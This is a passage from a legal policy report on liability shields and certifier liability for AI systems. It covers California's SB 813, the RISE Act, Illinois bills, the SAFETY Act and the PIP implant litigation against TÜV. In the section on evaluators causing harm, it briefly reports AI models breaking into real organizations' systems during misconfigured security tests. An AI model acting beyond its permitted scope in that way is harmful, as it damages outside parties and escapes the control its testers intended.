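Hardly anyone defends protecting a company that deceived the authority. The Michigan and Texas statutes both made exceptions for deception, and the argument that experts weighed the risk fails if the company hid the risk from them. It is harder to decide who may determine whether deception took place.

In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients hurt by bone screws sued a consultant that had helped the manufacturer get FDA clearance. They said the consultant had told the agency the screws were for arms and legs, although the real market was spinal surgery. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the claim. The FDA has its own powers to punish fraud, and the Court feared that the threat of such suits would lead companies to send the agency large numbers of unnecessary documents.

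*Buckman* then weakened the exceptions in state statutes. Two federal appeals courts, in cases about the Michigan and Texas laws, held that a patient could use the exception for deceiving the FDA only if the FDA itself had found deception. An injured person with strong evidence of concealment could therefore still lose because the agency had never investigated. A third appeals court allowed Michigan patients to prove the deception in court. The Supreme Court split 4 to 4 on that case in 2008, which left the disagreement unresolved.

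*Buckman* concerns deception of a federal agency, so it would not stop the patient in the hidden-fault case from proving that the developer withheld its trial results from the state. If the FDA had approved the agent, *Buckman* might block that proof, depending on the type of approval and which court heard the case.

The rule in *Albrecht* avoids much of this trouble. A drug company that wants protection must prove that it gave the FDA the relevant facts, so the patient does not have to prove fraud. A legislature could protect honest AI developers by adopting the same burden. The developer in the missed-fault case could meet it by producing its submissions, if they dealt with the risk of missed interactions. In the hidden-fault case, the developer would have to explain why its own failed trials were missing from the file.

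## Proposed safe harbors for certified AI systems

The drug and device companies in the previous section could point to an agency that had examined their products. Most AI developers have no such agency to apply to, so some reformers propose private certifiers instead. A developer would volunteer to meet a stricter standard than the law demands, a government-licensed certifier would check its work, and the developer would get some protection from lawsuits in return. California's legislature worked on such a bill for almost 18 months, but the resulting law provides for certifiers and gives developers almost none of the proposed protection.

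### The bargain

Dean Ball, a policy writer who went on to advise the White House on AI, set out a detailed version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his plan, a legislature creates a commission that licenses private certifiers with technical expertise and independence from the industry. Developers of the most advanced models can choose a certifier, meet its published safety standards and submit to regular audits. While a developer is certified, nobody can sue it in tort for harm caused by someone else's misuse of its model. If a criminal uses a certified model to write malware, the victim can sue the criminal but not the developer.

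A developer that is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent gets no protection. The commission can also revoke a careless certifier's license, and every developer with a certificate from that certifier then loses protection. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid certifiers that look likely to lose their licenses.

Ball prefers his plan to ordinary lawsuits because courts set standards only after someone is hurt, one case at a time, and juries may demand contradictory things of the same model. He also doubts that a public agency could hire enough experts or revise its rules fast enough. His plan builds on "regulatory markets", an earlier proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in which governments license private regulators that compete for customers.

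Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, sponsored the California bill, which in that state means promoting it from outside the legislature. The opening statement of the early drafts, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), said that a lower risk of litigation encourages investment and promotes "heightened care", and that certification would give companies a strong market advantage.

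The exchange is worthwhile for the public only if certification makes systems safer. In the previous section's example, an agent that renews prescriptions on its own seriously injures five patients per 100,000 renewals. Suppose certification requires extra tests that reduce this to three. Two patients avoid injury, and the other three lose some or all of their legal claims. That may be a good trade, but not if the developer would have run the same tests anyway, either to avoid negligence claims or because hospitals asked for them. A later section covers whether protection makes companies less careful.

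### California's SB 813

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in early 2025 as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. In March, he replaced the whole text with a certification scheme for AI.

#### The first AI draft

Under the draft of March 26, 2025, the state attorney general would designate private certifiers for three years at a time. A defendant sued over an injury or property damage caused by an AI system could defeat the claim by showing that the system had a valid certificate at the time. The only exception would be for intentional misconduct.

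The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the April hearing, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called this "near total immunity". The draft did not limit the defense to developers, so it would also have protected careless deployers. In the committee's example, a company buys certified driving software for its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from either the company or the developer. The committee added that deployers would have a reason not to look for dangers in a certified system, since it would be hard to show that a company unaware of a danger had acted intentionally.

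The certifiers would have faced little oversight. The attorney general could reject an applicant's plan for certifying systems but not change it, and each certifier would audit its own independence. The worst penalty a certifier could face was losing its designation. The committee also feared that competing certifiers would lower their standards to win customers.

Fathom told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations had the expertise to qualify, and that it was one of them. It therefore had a conflict of interest, because it was asking the state to create a legal protection that companies could get only from Fathom or a few rivals. This gave legislators good reason to examine closely the rules on certifiers' independence, which were among the weakest parts of the draft. The conflict does not prove that the design was bad, since people who know how to test AI are likely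 both to propose testing and to want to do it.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, opposed the bill, as did several trade groups whose members it would have shielded. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" had no objective meaning and that the bill kept industry out of the certifying bodies. TechNet wanted the state to rely on established standards organizations.

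The Consumer Attorneys argued that courts already let a company show that it met its duty of care by following a good industry standard. If the certifier's standard is sound, a careful company will probably win without any special defense. The defense would therefore change the result mostly in cases where the standard was inadequate. Supporters can answer that a company that eventually wins has still paid lawyers for years without being sure of winning. That justifies a quick way to dispose of weak claims, but the March draft offered much more.

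#### A presumption for developers only

McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption. If the system was certified when the injury occurred, the court would presume that the developer had exercised reasonable care, but deployers would get no such protection.

The presumption covered only whether the developer had exercised care, so it was no defense to a strict liability claim. It was also fairly easy to overcome. The amended text let the patient rebut it with admissible evidence "the court finds contrary to the presumption", which looks easier than proving that the developer was careless.

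#### The law that passed

The 2026 drafts dropped the presumption and renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs). By June, the bill would have created a state commission to write two levels of standards. Ordinary auditors would check systems against a minimum based on state law, and IVOs would assess whether systems substantially exceeded it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about health care, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. Later amendments removed the commission and both levels of standards.

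Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the rules for designating IVOs. The law does not require any company to hire one. An IVO may charge the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result.

Under Section 8898.4, if a lawsuit alleges that a defendant's development, modification or use of an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the action. This wording, which entered the bill in the summer of 2026, treats the audit as evidence of care, the second level of the scale at the start of this report.

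The audit may help a developer less than the developer hopes. An earlier draft defined an audit as a check on whether a system met minimum requirements for safety and reliability. The signed law defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An auditor might confirm that the developer of the prescription agent keeps a log of missed drug interactions and reviews it every week, without testing how many the agent misses.

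The parties may also disagree over which audits count. The final law no longer directs the state to write safety standards for AI systems. It directs the agency to consider existing standards when deciding who qualifies as an IVO, but it is unclear whether a standard "identified" in that way becomes one that an audit can follow under section 8898.4. A developer sued over an injury in 2027 may find that no such standard exists yet.

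#### Why would a company volunteer now?

McNerney's office calls the law a voluntary, first-in-the-nation framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Without the defense or the presumption, developers have much less legal reason to take part. The Senate committee suggested in 2025 that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward. A hospital that cannot test an agent itself might well pay more for one that an independent expert has examined.

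Other bills would make audits mandatory rather than voluntary. According to the Assembly committee, Illinois SB 315, which passed that state's legislature in the spring of 2026, requires annual outside audits of AI developers with large models and more than $500 million in revenue. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require large frontier developers to retain a federally licensed IVO to verify their compliance twice a year. In its summary of these bills, the committee mentions no liability protection in exchange for the audits.

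This weakens the case for offering immunity in exchange for an audit, since a government willing to require audits can get them without it. Fathom's side could still argue that compulsory audits usually check only the legal minimum and that companies need a reward to go beyond it. But the reward would then have to be for exceeding the minimum, as it was under the second level of standards in the June 2026 draft, not just for holding a certificate.

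### Other designs

#### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It covers AI that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other "learned professionals" use in their work for clients. The developer would be immune from civil claims over the AI's errors if it published certain documents, including a model card (a summary of how the system was trained and tested) and the specification for how the system should behave. The developer would also have to tell professionals about the system's known limits. Recklessness or deliberate misconduct would end the immunity.

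Senator Lummis's bill does not involve a certifier. It relies on the professional, who can read the documents, decide whether the tool suits the case, and answer for the decision as doctors already do. This is sensible when a doctor uses AI to suggest a diagnosis and has time to check it, but less so when the doctor has 200 suggestions to approve in a morning. Congress has not passed the bill, and Lummis is due to leave the Senate in January 2027.

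#### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois SB 3444, a 2026 bill, would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" caused by models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The bill defines critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify if it had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

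OpenAI supported SB 3444, arguing that it would reduce serious risks without a patchwork of conflicting state rules. Anthropic opposed it, objecting that publishing reports should not free a company from liability. The objection is persuasive, because the bill requires less than any other safe harbor discussed here and protects companies in the worst cases. The company writes its own reports, and no outsider has to find the model safe for the protection to apply. Both companies backed SB 315, the audit bill that the legislature did pass.

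A reasonable argument for limiting liability for catastrophes is that no company could pay for one and no insurer would cover it fully. Countries have dealt with that problem for nuclear power by capping the operator's liability and requiring insurance. SB 3444 would remove the liability without requiring anyone to set money aside for victims.

#### Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. A company can avoid a penalty if it discovers its own violation, for example through testing, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognized risk framework such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's.

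This safe harbor rewards a company for looking for problems, which addresses the California committee's worry about deployers that prefer not to know about them. But it protects the company only from the state's penalties, so an injured person can still sue for negligence or a defective product.

#### The SAFETY Act

Only one American safe harbor of this kind has a long record, and it covers anti-terrorism technology. After September 11, 2001, companies that made products such as bomb detectors feared that lawsuits over one missed bomb would bankrupt them. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act of 2002, which offers two levels of liability protection after a review by the Department of Homeland Security.

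The lower level, designation, caps the seller's total liability at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. It also bars punitive damages and sends all claims to federal court. The department holds that victims can sue only the seller, so the airport that bought the detector is protected too. The higher level, certification, requires evidence that the technology works as intended and is safe. It gives the seller a presumption that it is not liable at all, which victims can overcome only by proving fraud or willful misconduct in what the seller told the department.

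These protections apply only to claims arising from an act that the department has determined was terrorism. No court has properly tested them. MGM Resorts invoked the Act after the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas because its security contractor had SAFETY Act certification, but it later settled with the victims for up to $800 million. More than 20 years of experience show that companies will apply for such protection, but provide little evidence of how it would work for injured people.

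The Act's most useful feature for AI is that it ties liability protection to insurance. A designated seller has to hold a policy in exchange for the cap on its liability, so there should be some money to compensate victims.

#### Relief without certification

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national AI law. Its framework would shield developers from state penalties when third parties use their models unlawfully, according to Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. This is close to the protection Ball proposed, but Mondaq's account doesn't mention a certification requirement.

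The administration's Super Intelligence Force, the task force President Trump set up in the fall of 2026, has moved toward leniency for cyber incidents. In October it took a hard line with AI companies, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported. After it met on November 12, accounts of a softer policy appeared, but they disagree about who would benefit:

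- CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says officials discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, could report attacks without fear of legal consequences.
- Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes a request that regulators take no enforcement action against companies whose defenses AI has overwhelmed.
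- Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg, says agencies should limit liability for 12 months, perhaps longer, to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents.

If an AI agent broke into a hospital's records, the first two policies would help the hospital, and the third could help the company that built the agent. In every version, the task force addressed its request to government agencies, so the request may spare a company a fine but cannot by itself stop a patient from suing under state law. Companies would earn the relief by reporting an incident, so a company could qualify without having met any safety standard beforehand.

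### The designs compared

| Design | Who gets protection | From which claims | On what condition | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Frontier developers | Tort claims over misuse by others | Certificate from a licensed private body | Loss of the certificate or of the certifier's license; recklessness, deceit or gross negligence |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Anyone sued over the system | Injury and property damage | Valid certificate at the time of injury | Loss of the certificate; intentional misconduct |
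| SB 813, as amended in 2025 | Developers | Negligence, by a presumption of care | Valid certificate at the time of injury | Loss of the certificate; contrary evidence |
| SB 813, as signed | Anyone, but only with helpful evidence | Any action over harm from AI | Audit under an identified standard | No set end; an old audit persuades less |
| RISE Act | Developers | Errors when a professional uses the AI for a client | Published documents and warnings | Late updates to the documents; recklessness or deliberate misconduct |
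| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers of very costly models | Harm to 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage | Published safety reports | Intentional or reckless conduct |
| Texas | Developers and deployers | State penalties | Company finds its own violation | Not tied to a certificate |
| SAFETY Act | Sellers, and in effect their customers | Claims after an act of terrorism, above a cap | Federal review and insurance | Expiry; a significant change to the technology |

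### The prescription agent under each design

Suppose the clinic's agent has the certificate or documents each design requires, and then misses the interaction that costs the patient $1 million.

The March 2025 version of SB 813 is the worst for the patient. In the missed-fault case, neither the developer nor the clinic pays, even if the clinic ignored two warnings from pharmacists. In the hidden-fault case, the parties would argue over the word "intentional", because the developer deliberately concealed its failed trials but did not intend to hurt anyone. The clinic might also claim protection for the off-list renewal, since the draft made protection depend on whether the application had a certificate, not on whether the clinic had kept to the approved drugs.

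Under the later presumption, the patient could sue the clinic as if the certificate did not exist. The developer would start with an advantage on negligence in the missed-fault case, but evidence that it had never tested common drug combinations could remove it. In the hidden-fault case, the failed trials should be enough to remove it. Under the signed law, the jury would weigh the audit along with the other evidence.

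Even if Ball's proposal covered a specialized agent like this one, it would leave the developer open to liability in the missed-fault case, because the clinic used the agent as the developer intended and so did not misuse it. The proposal could help the developer in the case of the off-list renewal, where the developer could argue that the clinic had misused the agent. The patient would still have a strong claim against the clinic.

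Under the RISE Act, a developer with the required documents is immune while a doctor signs every prescription renewal, and the patient has to sue the doctor or the clinic. Once the agent renews prescriptions alone, no professional is using it to treat the patient in the ordinary sense, so the developer probably loses its immunity. Raising the autonomy limit would therefore increase the developer's liability. That is fair, but it gives the developer a reason to keep a doctor involved in name only. In Utah, where every prescription goes out under a physician's name, a developer could argue that the named physician is the professional user.

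Illinois SB 3444 would not affect liability for a single injury of this size, and few prescription agents would meet its $100 million training-cost threshold. If the bill did cover the agent's developer, the company might owe nothing when 100 patients were badly injured, though it would still owe compensation if only one was. The Texas safe harbor would not affect the patient's claim either.

The SAFETY Act does not cover prescriptions, but a legislature could copy its liability cap. Suppose the state required the developer to carry $5 million in insurance, and the same fault injured ten patients who each lost $1 million. Together they would recover only half their losses, and if the state also copied the rule that only the seller can be sued, they could not sue the clinic for the rest. They would recover less than they would by suing a rich, careless developer under ordinary negligence law,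 but much more than they would by suing an uninsured startup.

### What happens to a certificate when the limit goes up

Most of these designs attach protection to a system or a company, and a raised autonomy limit can change the risk without changing either. The 2025 drafts of SB 813 addressed change in one line, which required organizations applying to become certifiers to propose, among other things, "technical thresholds for updates requiring renewed certification". The bill did not set the thresholds, so each certifier would have chosen its own.

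A technical threshold works fairly well when the developer's update raises the limit. A certifier might require a new certificate whenever the developer replaces the underlying model or removes a confirmation step. But the clinic can also raise the limit by changing a permission setting, and the state can do so by adding 40 drugs to the approved list. Neither change updates the software that the certifier tested, so the developer would argue that its certificate is still valid. The patient would argue that the certifier tested an agent whose work a doctor checked, and that an agent working alone is a different application. Under the March 2025 draft, the whole $1 million could have depended on which of them was right.

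A later draft improved on this by requiring the state to consider how an IVO would monitor for new risks after someone modified a certified system and withdraw a certificate if the developer or deployer failed to correct a problem in time. The draft still focused on software modifications, and the signed law does not provide for certificates.

Under the SAFETY Act's stricter regulations, a designation ends automatically if the seller changes the technology in a way that could significantly reduce its safety or effectiveness, unless the department approves the change. Letting the prescription agent act without a doctor would probably count as such a change. The RISE Act is more lenient, giving a developer 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers an important new kind of failure. If a patient is injured on the tenth day, the developer might still be immune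 even though its published documents describe the old version.

Slow withdrawal of a certificate is a danger even if the autonomy limit never changes. Consumer and children's groups pointed out that the March 2025 draft would have protected a developer even after the certifier had started to withdraw its certificate. Withdrawal might take 60 days, during which an agent that handles 50,000 renewals a year would issue about 8,200. Patients would bear the risk of a system that its certifier no longer trusted.

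A legislature that wants a safe harbor could avoid most of these problems by writing the autonomy limit into the certificate. The autonomy certificate that Feng and colleagues propose already states the highest level at which an agent may operate. Protection would then cover only actions within the tested limit and would end as soon as the certifier suspended the certificate. If the clinic switched on unsupervised renewals early, the developer and the clinic would keep their protection for prescriptions that a doctor had signed and lose it for the rest. They would have to wait for new tests before protection covered the higher limit, which would be expensive for a developer that updates its agent every month.

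## The view that a careless certifier should answer

A safe harbor can leave the patient with nobody to sue. If a certificate protects the developer, and the clinic reasonably trusted that certificate, the patient bears the $1 million loss even though the certifier was paid to look for this kind of fault. Supporters of certifier liability say a certifier that tested carelessly should pay, whether or not the law protects anyone else.

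The clinic cannot test the model and the patient never chose it, so both depend on the certifier. The state does too when it approves the list of drugs. The certificate is part of the reason doctors no longer check the renewal. If the certifier does its work badly, probably nobody will notice before a patient is hurt.

The developer usually pays for the testing and wants its system to pass, so a strict certifier may lose the customer. (The Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf had a plainer conflict of interest, because they worked for the developer.) A lenient certifier risks its reputation, but the people it endangers are not its customers and cannot take their business elsewhere. A right to sue would give them some leverage over it.

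Under this view, the certifier is liable only if the patient proves that it was careless and that competent testing would have prevented the injury. The certifier would owe nothing for the off-list renewal, since it never certified the agent for those drugs.

### When a certifier owes a duty to a stranger

The patient has no contract with the certifier. American courts often decide whether such a person can sue by applying section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), an earlier edition of the American Law Institute's summary of case law. It covers anyone who undertakes a service for someone else and should recognize that the service is necessary to protect a third person. If they perform it carelessly, they can be liable for the third person's physical harm in any of three situations:

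- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- They had taken on a duty that their client owed to the third person.
- The harm happened because the client or the third person relied on the service.

The first condition, that the certifier's carelessness increased the risk, is harder to meet than it looks. A laboratory that misses a fault in a toaster usually leaves the toaster as dangerous as it was before, and many courts say that this does not increase the risk. The prescription agent is different because a doctor signed every renewal until the certificate helped to remove that check. The certifier would reply that the state and the clinic removed the doctor.

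Whether reliance can be proved may depend on who hired the certifier. The patient probably never saw the certificate, so the patient's lawyer would have to show that the certifier's client relied on it. That is easy if the client was the clinic. If it was the developer, the certifier can say that the developer knew its own product better than any outsider and relied on nobody. A court might still find that the developer had handed the certifier part of its duty to test.

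Section 324A covers only physical harm, so it would not help a business that lost money because of a certified agent's mistake.

#### American testing laboratories

In 1967 a federal court in Delaware let a man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher sue Underwriters Laboratories, which had tested and approved the design. Two years later, a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal sue the magazine's publisher for carelessly misrepresenting them, because the publisher profited from a seal meant to persuade people to buy. But the court refused to apply strict product liability, since the publisher had not made or sold the shoes. In 1994 another California appeals court applied section 324A to a plumbing association that had listed substandard plastic pipe.

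Courts disagree more when a certifier is accused of setting a careless standard than when it is accused of a careless inspection. The American Association of Blood Banks inspected and accredited blood banks, and in the early 1980s it did not recommend a test that might have screened out some blood carrying HIV. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in 1996 that the association owed a duty to a patient infected by a transfusion. A California appeals court held in 1999 that it owed no duty to an infected child, partly because scientists were still arguing at the time about what to do.

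The missed fault in the clinic example is more like the blood cases than the fire extinguisher case. The certifier may have run every test on its list correctly but drawn up a poor list. Still, if pharmacists already knew about the interaction, the patient has a stronger claim than the plaintiff had in the California blood case.

#### An aircraft inspector and a ship surveyor

Two English cases from the 1990s seem to conflict. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), a passenger was injured when a light aircraft built from a kit crashed on a test flight. The builder had fitted a gearbox that did not suit the propeller, and an inspector from the Popular Flying Association had certified the aircraft as fit to fly. The Court of Appeal held that both the inspector and the association owed the passenger a duty of care. (It was ruling on a preliminary question, so it did not decide whether they had in fact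 been careless.)

In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a cargo ship developed cracks in its hull on a voyage from South America. A surveyor for a classification society, a private body that certifies ships as seaworthy, first called for permanent repairs. The shipowners objected to the cost, and the surveyor accepted temporary ones. The ship sank about a week later with cargo worth roughly $6 million. The cargo's owners recovered $500,000 from the shipowners, whose liability was limited by law, and sued the society for the rest. The House of Lords ruled 4 to 1 that the society owed them no duty.

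The clearest difference is that one case concerned injury to a person and the other concerned a merchant's goods, and English judges impose a duty much more readily for physical injury. International rules also already divided the risk between ship and cargo, and both sides insured against it. Letting the cargo owners sue the surveyor would have upset that division and added another layer of insurance. The injured passenger had made no such bargain. The inspector also had direct control over the danger, because the aircraft could not lawfully have flown without his certificate. The classification society's nonprofit, public-spirited role, to which the Lords gave some weight, cannot explain the difference, because the flying association was not run for profit either.

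The patient's position resembles the passenger's. A hospital chain that lost revenue because a certified scheduling agent double-booked its operating rooms would be more like the cargo owners, because it could have insured itself or negotiated better terms with the developer.

### The PIP breast implants

The fullest test of certifier liability began with Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap homemade silicone gel instead of the gel it had declared. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, PIP sold almost a million defective implants between 2001 and 2010, leaving an estimated 400,000 victims, mostly in Latin America. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was sentenced to four years in prison for fraud.

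PIP went bankrupt and, Associated Press reported, could not pay damages, so the women turned to TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had certified the implants. TÜV was a "notified body", a private organization that an EU country authorizes to check products before they carry the CE mark and go on sale across the EU. Euronews (2021) reported that one of TÜV's lawyers suggested claimants had made it a scapegoat because it was solvent. The lawyer was probably right about why they chose TÜV, but a defendant's ability to pay does not affect whether it was careless.

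#### What TÜV checked

TÜV reviewed the design file for the implants and audited PIP's quality system, which covered its procedures for buying materials, making implants and handling complaints. EU law did not ordinarily require TÜV to test finished implants. It visited PIP 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never recorded a breach of the rules, Le Quotidien du Médecin reports. PIP had listed the approved gel in its paperwork while using a different one in its factory, and Mas's conviction included defrauding TÜV.

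#### The 2017 ruling and the German cases

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the law on medical devices required.

The EU court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and it left national law to decide when a careless notified body must compensate them.

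The German court then dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, because nothing in the facts before it showed that TÜV had received a warning. The courts in that case had worked on the basis that TÜV never examined PIP's business records. In 2020, in a claim by a German health insurer, the same court held that the rules on notified bodies do protect patients, so breaking them can lead to damages in Germany. It sent the case back to a lower court to examine whether there had been warning signs. No German judgment ordering TÜV to compensate a patient is widely known.

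#### The French cases

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV and its French subsidiary liable in 2013 and ordered them to pay a provisional €3,400 to each of about 1,700 women. TÜV paid €5.8 million before an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in July 2015, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* (2015). The women faced having to repay the money until France's highest court overturned that decision in October 2018 and sent the case to the Paris appeals court. In 2021 that court held TÜV liable, but only for the period from September 2006.

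A second, larger group had won in Toulon in 2017. According to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the court upheld that result for 13,456 women in February 2021 but rejected 6,205 others because their documents did not show that they had the model that TÜV certified. Each successful claimant got €3,000, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), for a total of about €40 million. The final amounts depend on individual medical assessments and can be much higher. Thirteen women later won between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each, averaging €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

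On May 25, 2023, France's highest court for civil cases confirmed that TÜV was liable. The official summary of the main ruling, Cour de cassation (2023), lists the warnings that should have led to an unannounced visit. PIP had bought too little authorized gel to make its implants, and in 2004 it had bought none. TÜV's auditors had access to the accounts that showed this. They had also found serious, repeated departures from the approved quality system, but played them down in their reports and recommended keeping the certificate. The court noted that the subsidiary had grown steadily closer to PIP. In a companion ruling that day, the court referred to a November 2004 audit at which the auditors should have spotted the shortfall in gel purchases.

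The court therefore struck down the September 2006 cutoff, which had cost several hundred women their claims. It also allowed claims from women outside the EU, because people there trusted the CE mark too. It accepted that women with the wrong gel could recover damages for anxiety. The unresolved cases went to the Lyon appeals court. TÜV's lawyer said the rulings did not end the dispute and thousands of individual assessments were still under way. The same court held again in January and June 2024 that a certifier can be liable for failing to make inspections that could have exposed a defect, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

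#### Why the results differ

The German and French courts both applied the EU court's test, that a certifier must investigate once it has a warning. The German courts saw no warning in Schmitt's case, while the French courts saw purchase figures that could not be reconciled with the number of implants. Much of the difference therefore comes from the evidence each court had, so claimants are in a stronger position if they can get the auditor's files.

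The EU has since tightened the rule. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to make at least one unannounced visit to a manufacturer every five years. A certifier that skipped this visit could no longer defend itself as TÜV did in Germany.

The 6,205 rejected claims are a warning for AI. If the certifier tested version 4.1 of an agent and a patient cannot show which version renewed their prescription, the certifier will argue that it never certified the version that hurt the patient. Clinics would need to record the version with every renewal.

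### What the new laws require of AI assessors

California and Illinois both passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, and neither says when an auditor must compensate an injured person.

#### California's AB 1405

California enacted AB 1405 together with SB 813, the law on independent verification organizations. From January 1, 2029, only auditors on a public register may conduct the audits of internal controls that SB 813 covers. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not audit systems they helped to build or have interests that would impair their independence. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, was an employee of the client with significant responsibility for the subject of the audit. Licensed accountants can meet these requirements by following their profession's standards.

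The audit report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least 10 years. These two rules may matter more to an injured patient than the rules on independence. If the auditor wrote that the developer had refused to hand over records of its failed trials, but still signed off on the controls, the patient's lawyer would have written evidence that the auditor knew about the gap. But a clear statement of limits can also protect a careful auditor, because it shows what the auditor never agreed to check.

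An auditor that breaks the rules can be removed from the register and referred to the state attorney general. The law does not mention damages for injured people or require auditors to carry insurance.

#### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, now the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The act requires annual audits of the largest developers, beginning in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the frontier AI laws in California and New York do not require independent audits.

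The auditor must have access to expertise in frontier model safety, as well as competence in auditing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits fees that depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. A lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a redacted version.

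Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and its penalties fall on developers, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the National Law Review (2026). The audit provisions set no liability for the auditor, but they do not rule out an ordinary negligence claim, and courts in Illinois and California already use section 324A.

Such a claim by the clinic's patient would fail. The Illinois audit covers how a developer manages catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Even if the prescription agent ran on an audited model, the auditor would not have undertaken to check drug interactions.

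The EU AI Act requires notified bodies to carry appropriate liability insurance unless their government takes on the liability. National law determines when they are liable, as it did for TÜV under the medical device rules.

#### When the evaluator causes the harm

Testing an AI agent can itself harm outsiders. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. An outside evaluator's configuration error was blamed. It is not publicly known who bore the organizations' losses. A claim against an evaluator over such a break-in would be simpler than a claim over a missed fault, because the evaluator would have directly helped to cause the harm rather than only failed to discover a danger someone else had created.

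### Should only gross negligence count?

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, suggest a narrower rule for certifiers. They are concerned with AI agents that act inside a user's accounts on digital platforms, for example by comparing products and booking travel. Under their proposal, a platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated. The independent certifier would have primary responsibility for:

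- grossly negligent review
- corrupt certification
- conflicts of interest that it did not manage
- failure to update its standards after a risk became known
- failure to follow its published procedures.

The paper calls this list a "possible allocation of primary responsibility". It bases the allocation on which party can best control each risk and does not derive it from its economic model. The paper does not expressly say that a certifier should be immune from liability for ordinary carelessness, but if a legislature treated the list as complete, most ordinary mistakes of judgment would go uncompensated.

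Under such a rule, the patient's claim over the missed fault would depend heavily on what the certifier had promised. If it had published a procedure to test the 500 most common drug combinations but tested only 400, the patient could sue without proving gross negligence. If its procedure called for only 50 and it tested all 50, the patient would probably lose unless the certifier knew that 50 was too few. A certifier could protect itself by promising less, so the rule would work much better if a public body set the minimum procedure.

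TÜV might well have been liable even under this narrower rule. It had become too close to a company it audited, and its auditors played down repeated problems there, which looks like an unmanaged conflict of interest. The rule would mainly help an independent certifier that made an honest mistake.

Claimants could still find it hard to prove their case. Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society, over the 2002 oil spill from the tanker *Prestige*. A US appeals court rejected the claim in 2012 because Spain had too little evidence of recklessness. The court did not decide whether the society owed Spain a duty. A single patient would also struggle to prove recklessness, since a national government failed to do so after years of litigation.

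### Objections

#### The fees are too small

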